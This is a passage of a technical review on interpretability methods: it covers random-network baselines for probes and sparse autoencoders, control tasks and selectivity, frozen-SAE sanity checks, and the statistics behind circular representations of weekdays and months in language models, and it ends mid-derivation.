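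Rejection at a token can mean that its neighbourhood is irregular or that the surface bends more sharply there than the assumed reach allows. The test doesn't distinguish between these, and the researchers set the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Uneven density can also cause a rejection. If a ball around an isolated token grows until it meets a dense cluster, the count of tokens inside it jumps and the slope rises, even when all the tokens lie on a flat plane. The test doesn't reject more than 99.8% of tokens, but this doesn't show that their neighbourhoods are manifolds.

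The slopes vary greatly with scale. In Llemma7B, the median dimension was 4,096 (the full width of the space) at small radii and 11 at larger ones. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found a wide range of dimensions across tokens, and the tokens with low dimensions often had neighbours with related meanings. A single dimension for a whole embedding probably averages over very different neighbourhoods, whether or not any of them is irregular in the strict sense.

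Robinson and colleagues expect prompts containing irregular tokens to produce less stable responses. They prove that irregularities can persist into a model's output under certain conditions, but they did not measure any responses. Comparing how much answers vary across paraphrases with and without the listed tokens would test the prediction. The control tokens would need to be equally rare, since rare tokens might make answers unstable even if they are not irregular.

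## Probes that succeed on untrained networks

To test whether a network represents some property of the input, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, they conclude that the network represents the property. But probes can also predict many properties from the activations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

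### The dead salmon

The usual comparison for this problem is a brain scan of a dead fish. In a 2009 experiment, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed a dead salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people felt (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They tested every voxel (a small cube of the scan) for a difference between photographs and rest, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column passed.

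A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so noise alone would produce about 130 false positives at that threshold. When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no significant voxels remained, even when they allowed an error rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* used such a correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that an analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its opening example is Google's language model BERT with random weights. The researchers took 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated every principal component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe on the same activations also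 predicted sentiment better than chance.

The paper calls the correlations the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. In the harder cases, a probe's accuracy is far above chance but no higher than on a random network. The correction can't help there, because the probe's success isn't noise. The salmon analogy is weakest in these harder cases, which matter most for probing. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, whereas an untrained network receives the whole sentence and its activations depend on every word.

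### Saliency maps, random encoders and control tasks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, change when the classifier's weights are randomized. They randomized the layers one after another, starting from the output. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same throughout, so they can't reveal what the classifier has learned. Maps from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change.

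As the researchers randomized a network's weights, methods that multiply a gradient by the input still produced maps in which a bird from the original picture was visible, but the signs of the values soon became unrelated to the original ones. The bird remained visible because of the multiplication. In a picture of a digit on a black background, for example, the product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, so the digit shows up whatever the weights are. The same happened when the researchers instead trained networks on shuffled labels.

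Early evidence that probes can succeed on untrained networks came from sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for these encoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it among the first works to show that probes could recover information from randomized networks. *No Training Required* (2019) ran the same tasks on encoders that pass pretrained word vectors through random weights. These random encoders were very competitive with trained ones on tasks that mostly require picking out certain words, such as identifying tense.

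Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the network. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "love" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as

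selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is no better at predicting real tags but far better at memorizing arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective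 on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Critics objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that real tags depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the best model for the control task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, though another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, a doubt that seems justified because activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using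 the activations, so a probe that must memorize a lot scores worse.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends selectivity but describes the control labels only as random labels for inputs, omitting the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. Without that rule, no probe could beat chance on new text, and selectivity would only measure how far accuracy on the real task exceeds chance.

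### Three probes against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the untrained baseline into a formal test and applies it to three properties. The test statistic is a linear probe's score on held-out data, and the null distribution comes from the scores of the same probe trained on 100 randomized copies of the network.

| Property | Network | Kept in the random copies | Result |
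|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, 1,000 sentences | BERT | Architecture | Every layer far above guessing, none distinguishable from the random copies |
| Part of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | Architecture | Only the middle layers above the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Architecture and trained token embeddings | Final layers above the random copies |

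Training may have taught BERT something about sentiment that this comparison failed to detect. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from 900 sentences with 768 coordinates each, so it had almost as many weights as examples. Such probes are noisy and can miss a real difference between the trained and random networks. The gap between the two networks also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger sample might have revealed a real difference.

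The trained network's advantage on parts of speech was considerably smaller over random networks than over always guessing the most common tag. Accuracy still peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier research on BERT.

The third experiment re-tests a well-known claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models contain linear representations of space, from which a probe can predict a place's location. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, a linear probe on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). R² fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers exceeded this random-layer baseline by about 25 of the baseline's standard deviations, though the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight.

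The comparison with random layers can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. A model whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45, the same as the embeddings, and would still beat the random layers' 0.38. Showing that the layers add spatial information that a linear probe can read would require the final layer to score higher than the embeddings.

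The paper also says that no dead salmons can remain after full randomization, but the test can still produce false positives at up to its error rate. If researchers test each of BERT's twelve layers at the 5% level, an untrained network would pass in at least one layer up to 46% of the time if the layers were independent. As with similarity scores, researchers have to repeat the search over layers when they build the null distribution.

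### Why random networks support probes

An untrained network gives each word its own random vector, and a probe can learn the rest from the labels. Suppose the vectors v_i have length one and the activation for a sentence is the average of its words' vectors. Give each positive word a score s_i of 1, each negative word −1 and every other word 0. The probe

w = Σ s_i v_i

then has a dot product of about s_i with each word's vector, because random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Its output for a sentence is therefore roughly the sum of the words' scores divided by the length of the sentence.

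The approximation adds some noise. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors is typically 1/√768, or 0.036. With 30 scored words and a sentence of 20 words, about 600 such products add up to an error of about 0.036 × √600 = 0.9. A sentence with two positive words then scores 2, give or take 0.9, so the probe would usually classify it correctly. The probe learned from the labels that "wonderful" and "superb" are both positive, and nothing in the network connects the two words.

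Random layers mostly preserve this information. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so the original vectors remain part of the sum. Multiplying by a random matrix also roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and a square random matrix is invertible with probability one. As Hewitt and Liang note, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A linear probe is more limited, so the R² for places could fall from 0.45 to 0.38 even if the random layers lost no information.

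The same shortcut works for parts of speech. From a few labelled examples, a probe learns that the random vector for "the" belongs to a determiner, and it can then tag every later "the". Testing on words missing from the probe's training data blocks this shortcut. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on whether one word names a kind of another, as "bird" does for "animal". Accuracy was above 90% when the more specific word was in the probe's training data, and below 60%, close to chance, when neither word was.

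Researchers who want an untrained baseline therefore have to choose between randomizing the whole network and keeping the trained embeddings. Comparison with a fully random network measures everything that training contributed, whereas keeping the trained embeddings limits the measurement to what the later layers contributed. In the experiment on places, a baseline with trained embeddings includes the embeddings' R² of 0.45, even though that score is itself a product of training, perhaps because the names of neighbouring places occur in similar text. A completely random Pythia would presumably score much lower, though it might still do better than chance, because pieces of names such as "San" and "burg" are more common in some regions than others.

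### What matching the baseline means

Even an untrained network has structure. Adebayo and colleagues stress that a network's architecture has an important effect on its representations. If a probe does no better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the property may be present in both, so the result isn't evidence that the information is absent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and warns against concluding that BERT's early and late layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers. It responds that the relevant measure is how much better a probe does on the trained network than on random ones. Comparing the probe with guessing can't separate what the network computed from what was already in the input.

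This is a good answer for claims about training, but the gain in accuracy over an untrained network can understate what training did. If word identity alone lets a probe reach 90%, even a perfect representation can add only ten points. A small gain also doesn't show that the network ignores the property, because later layers can use information from the embeddings. The paper suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the tokens. A random network should then score close to chance, which would leave more room for a gain.

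The paper lists several other nulls, but not all of them suit probes, and one that doesn't is a random rotation of all the activations. A linear probe can undo any rotation by rotating its own weights, so with the usual training methods it would score the same on every null draw as on the original activations. With B draws, the p-value would be (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however well the network represents the property. Random rotations are better for testing claims about individual coordinates.

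Researchers can also compare the network with partly trained versions of itself to see when the gain over the untrained network appears. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally for studying models as snapshots of a training process, and cite evidence that representations of syntax develop before those of meaning. They also warn that results can depend on the random seed, so one trained network may not be typical of others with the same design.

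### Shuffled labels, permuted coordinates and random vectors

Two studies from 2026 use controls that need less compute and don't involve untrained networks. Zeng and Wang gave language models a game with four nonsense words, each requiring the response "left" or "right". Every 15 to 32 trials, a hidden change of context reversed all the correct responses. A model that infers the change from one mistake can answer correctly for the other words before seeing them in the new context. The researchers tested whether the models' activations encoded the current context.

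Cao and colleagues trained probes to recognize six relations between words, such as synonymy or part and whole, and a seventh class for unrelated words. They also trained the same probes on random vectors and subtracted those scores from the original ones.

| Control | Used for | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels (Zeng and Wang) | How well a linear classifier separates two contexts | The activations and the number of each label | The link between labels and activations |
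| Coordinates permuted separately in each condition (Zeng and Wang) | Whether the classifier works in new conditions, and whether the conditions share parallel directions | The values and the arrangement of trials within each condition | Directions that several conditions share |
| Random vectors (Cao and colleagues) | How well a probe recognizes word relations | The labels and the number of dimensions | Everything the activations contain about the words |

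Random vectors are the weakest of these null baselines because they contain no information about the input. An untrained network's representations would at least identify the words. The difference probably matters little in this study, because Cao and colleagues used different words in the training and test data, so memorizing them would not have helped.

Their comparison with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaMA-3.1-8B beat its random control by an average of 0.24, and fastText beat its own by 0.16, two thirds as much. For synonyms, both had an advantage of 0.10.

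Zeng and Wang's nulls have a different weakness. The classifier's accuracy was close to 0.90, both overall and in new conditions, even before the model received the next word and in sessions where it failed to infer the change of context. This accuracy may have little to do with whether the network represents the context. Each prompt contains the whole history of the game and grows by one line per trial, so activations from neighbouring trials are likely to be similar whatever the network has learned. Since a context lasts for a whole block of trials, the classifier could learn to recognize each block from its activations. Testing on new conditions wouldn't prevent this, because they come from the same blocks.

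An untrained network could pass for the same reason, so it is an obvious control that is missing. Shuffling labels trial by trial removes the advantage of recognizing a block, much as shuffling the order of points removes the smoothness that produces false waves in PCA. A stricter null would randomly assign context labels to whole blocks. Sessions had at least ten blocks, and ten blocks can be split equally between two contexts in 252 ways, which is enough for a useful test.

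This problem affects the comparison between sessions with and without inference less, but larger models inferred the change more often, and the context was also easier to decode from their activations. Because the researchers shuffled the session labels across all models, model size could account for some of the difference. Their interventions are better evidence, since training models only to make the directions between conditions parallel raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%.

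*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build a known shortcut into a control. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often from earlier positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control, following Hewitt and Liang, gives all activations at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. Their average advantage in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure) was 0.263 in the Qwen model and 0.284 in the LLaMA model.

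## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Probes can find only properties that researchers have labelled in advance, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no labels, to discover what a network represents. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set. The set contains tens of thousands of directions, and researchers usually have a language model judge them. To test these judgements, one study trained ordinary SAEs on random networks, and another trained partly random SAEs on ordinary networks. In both studies, many scores stayed close to those of ordinary SAEs trained on ordinary networks.

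### The loss function

For an activation x, an SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is its direction. The encoder (W_E and b_E) determines which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder (W_D and b_D) adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild x. Training minimizes

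‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_i|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

If activations often contain a component of 3 along one direction and 4 along a perpendicular direction, representing these with two latents adds 3 + 4 = 7 to the sparsity penalty, while a single latent along their sum adds √(9 + 16) = 5. An SAE therefore tends to assign a separate latent to any vector that recurs often, whether or not the network uses it.

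Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active latents for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to the average over a batch of tokens.

### Descriptions written and tested by a language model

To score a latent, researchers give a language model the passages that activate the latent most, and the model writes a description. A model then uses the description to make predictions about new passages. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually AUROCs or plain accuracies, so guessing gives 0.5.

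These scores can reflect real differences between networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for neurons in a network that allows only a few to be active at once, and 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. But a high score means only that a short description predicts when a unit is active, and the pattern described might already have been in the text.

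### Five versions of the same network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
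| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Gaussian noise, matched in the same way | Gaussian noise, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | The model's own values before training | The model's own values before training |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

Each TopK SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer has coordinates, with 32 active at a time. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

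In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained network and all three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. The step 0 version differed more from the trained network than the re-randomized versions did, probably because training changes the size of the weights and re-randomization preserves the trained size.

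The overlap depends on model size. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), where description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Many of the random transformer's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for the rest.

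Heap and colleagues expected trained and random networks to differ in how abstract their features were. As a rough measure, they took the passages that activate a latent most, added up its activity for each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if the latent activates on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones.

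The paper's appendix lists two randomly chosen features per layer for Pythia-6.9B, which allows a small comparison. For each network, the averages below cover six features from layers 0, 4 and 8 combined, and four from layers 12 and 16.

| Network | Fuzzing score, layers 0–8 | Fuzzing score, layers 12–16 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
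| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Ten features per network are too few to tell whether the trained network's higher scores are real. The entropy difference in the deeper layers is much clearer. At layer 16, one feature of the re-randomized network responded to the word "record" and almost nothing else, and scored 0.969. A feature of the trained network at the same layer responded to many different numbers, mostly in street addresses, and scored 0.957.

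Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since the meaningless control has the highest entropy. A latent that responded to "bank" only in text about rivers would have zero entropy even though it depends on context. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

Individual features also show that fuzzing can give a high score to a wrong description. One feature of the re-randomized network responded to the ending of words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "headhunted". Its description incorrectly gave the trigger as "ol", often as a suffix, but still scored 0.926, perhaps because the testing model only had to identify the marked tokens as word endings. The opposite error occurred in the trained network, where a feature for part of the name "Procter" got a vague description about word fragments and scored 0.713.

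### Why random networks have describable features

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose that a token's vector is x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has only a few non-zero entries. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may be able to find them just as before.

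The second explanation is that random networks create sparsity themselves. In a toy experiment, the researchers built inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise. SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured inputs than to reconstruct the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was small, so the output of such a network looks fairly sparse whatever the input. GloVe word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

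The examples suggest a simple version of the first one. As in the probing experiments, each token's fixed vector survives the random layers, and using a latent for a vector that recurs so often should reduce the loss. Each SAE on Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, more than enough for about 50,000 tokens. That many aren't essential, since SAEs with only 4,096 latents scored about as well on Pythia-1B. A latent for one token is also the easiest kind to describe and test. The control's failure fits this explanation too, because its tokens have no fixed vectors.

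The control therefore shows that the score depends on consistent token vectors, but not that it requires a trained network. A stricter comparison would measure how well the token alone predicts each latent's activity and credit the description only for improvement over that baseline.

### A synthetic test with known features

All the SAEs in Heap's experiment were fully trained, so the experiment can't show whether the scores detect a good SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, starting with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

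When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Explained variance is generally a poor measure of whether an SAE has recovered rare features. At the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can miss most of the features with little loss of explained variance.

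### Three frozen baselines

On real activations nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained SAEs with three that could learn only in part:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random and fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

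The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents out of 73,728, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. Editing replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, to test whether the model then outputs that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French.

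| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE had an average description accuracy of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one had 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

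Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had three training runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this overstates the baselines' performance, because the headline figures use the best of the three baselines for each measure.

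The frozen-decoder baseline still learns from the data because its encoder is trained. Description scores and probing depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the stricter one for these two measures. It did clearly worse than the frozen-decoder baseline. The frozen decoder also reflects the data, since its directions were drawn from Gaussian noise with the covariance of the real activations. When they were drawn uniformly from the whole space instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

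The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it is the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being free to reach a given feature exactly is below 10^−315, but partial alignment is much easier. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which allows a turn of 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, it can still reach 0.31. With that limit, probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, a stronger result for the baseline than the headline comparison.

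An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485. The trained SAEs there scored only about 0.53, and those at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B about 0.51. Hardly any edits worked in these two layers, so the close agreement between trained SAEs and baselines is weak evidence about how they compare. At layer 12, where editing did work, the trained SAE scored well above the fully frozen decoder and encoder baselines, but not well above the soft-frozen decoder.

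### A trained network or a trained SAE?

Heap and colleagues test whether a score can distinguish a trained network from a random one, while Korznikov and colleagues test whether it can distinguish a trained SAE from a frozen one. A score can pass one test and fail the other. Explained variance, for example, is similar for trained and random networks, but it separated trained SAEs from frozen ones every time. The entropy measure separated trained networks from random ones, but it might not separate a trained SAE from a frozen one. Neither study supports the stronger claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks, as both teams acknowledge.

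According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted Heap's results as valid but thought they were partly due to the automated descriptions used in scoring.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) supports their suspicion. It repeated the scoring with different texts, example passages, wordings and models to write the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For fuzzing, stable differences between features accounted for at most 35% of the variation in scores under any of these changes. Detection was the most reliable of the four methods tested, but even its ten highest-scoring features were no more likely than chance to stay in the top ten with new example passages. Average scores were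 much steadier, so this instability is a bigger problem for rankings of individual features than for Heap's averages over 100 latents.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures how far apart two single-run scores must be to differ reliably. For a different SAE on the Gemma-2-2B layer that Korznikov used, the threshold was 0.016 for description accuracy and 0.035 for probing. In Korznikov's results, the soft-frozen SAE's deficit of 0.02 to 0.03 in description accuracy is therefore probably real, while the frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 in probing could be noise. Probing with 113 datasets instead of five lowered the threshold to 0.004 and would make the comparison much more precise.

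Chanin also tested probing on artificial data, where its rankings of SAEs mostly matched how well they had recovered the true features. Two other common benchmarks did far worse. Both gave SAEs lower scores as training went on, and one ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. So probing can help researchers choose between trained SAEs, even though a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

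Human-labelled concepts make better measures possible. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents in image models to attributes such as a bird's breast pattern. They then edited photographs to change one attribute and scored whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. The score was well above zero for trained SAEs and close to zero for untrained ones, whereas one existing measure scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. However, their untrained SAE had learned nothing, which makes it easier to beat than the frozen baselines. The test also changes the input, so it shows what a latent responds to but not whether the network uses that latent.

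The best evidence for SAEs comes from features that random networks don't reproduce. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers where SAEs extracted meaningful structure far better from trained networks than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or tied to any particular token. This also makes chess a fairer test, because an SAE is less likely to do well by recognizing single tokens alone.

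## The circle of weekdays and months

Researchers also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the best-known circle in a language model. Engels and colleagues were looking for features that need more than one direction. Because of its sparsity penalty, an SAE tends to cover a circle with many directions and use only one or two at a time. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping an SAE's directions by similarity should put those that cover the circle in the same group.

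The researchers grouped the directions of an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's latents and plotted the results on up to four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5). One cluster gave the circle of weekdays, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The circles were usually clearest on components 2 and 3. The first component mostly reflected intensity, which set the distance from the centre, so the full shape resembles a cone. The circles in Mistral 7B also came from SAEs.

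### When a feature counts as irreducible

Points spread over a plane may only be two one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
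- Mixture: the data consist of separate groups, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is a set of dog breeds with one direction each, where only one direction is active at a time.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper measures how close they come:

S = min over rotations of I(a; b)

M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²] )

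S is the smallest mutual information between a and b (how well one can be predicted from the other) over all rotations. Any Gaussian cloud has S = 0, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. M is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band across the plane, whose width is set by ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

When the researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is a check on their choice and not an independent discovery. Under a second way of combining the scores, the months fell to 105th.

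The scores do little to distinguish a continuous circle from a set of clusters. The best band holds about 22% of the points when they fill a ring, and 29% (two clusters out of seven) when they form tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon. Under a strict reading, the definition would even make seven isolated points reducible, because a line through any two of them contains a lower-dimensional part of the data.

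### The odds of calendar order

A plane chosen in advance shows the seven days in calendar order by luck with probability 14/5,040, or 1/360. If researchers search m independent planes, the chance that at least one of them shows it is

1 − (359/360)^m

For the months, 19,958,400 replaces 360.

| Planes searched | Weekdays in order by luck | Months in order by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.000005% |
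| 10 | 2.7% | 0.00005% |
| 320 | 59% | 0.0016% |
| 4,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.02% |

Researchers can easily reach 320 planes by examining every pair of the five leading components in each layer of a 32-layer model. These planes aren't independent, so the real chance is probably below 59%.

Engels and colleagues had up to 4,000 planes for GPT-2, but most of them could not have shown a weekday circle, because a cluster can show weekday order only if it contains all seven days. For a single weekday cluster with four planes, the chance that at least one plane shows the days in order by accident is about 1%. A fair count of the opportunities for coincidence would also include the other layers and models they examined, and any other set of seven things they would have reported.

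A seven-point circle found by searching through planes is therefore weak evidence on its own. After the usual correction for searching, it is significant at the 5% level only if the search covered no more than 18 planes. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the plane on one set of data and testing the order on another, or by using a statistic that doesn't involve a plane. Gupta and colleagues checked their own work the second way. They found the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days, using distances in the full space, and it followed the calendar in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The probability of each match by chance is 1/360. For three independent matches it would be about 1 in 47 million, but models trained on similar text are not independent. The month circle doesn't require these precautions, because no realistic search would produce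 it by chance.

### How word counts make a circle

Karkada and colleagues start from a table that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

P_ij is the probability of the pair, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the two words. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Word embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this table.

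Suppose that the entries for months depend only on the interval between them, so that M_ij = C(i − j), where intervals wrap around the year and C(d) = C(−d). Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. Multiply it by a cosine wave that goes round k times a year, and write j as i − d:

Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12)

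with λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The last step expands the cosine of a difference. That also gives terms in sin(2πkd/12), but they cancel in pairs because C(d) = C(−d). The table has returned the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If the pair with k = 1 is the strongest, the two leading coordinates of month i are

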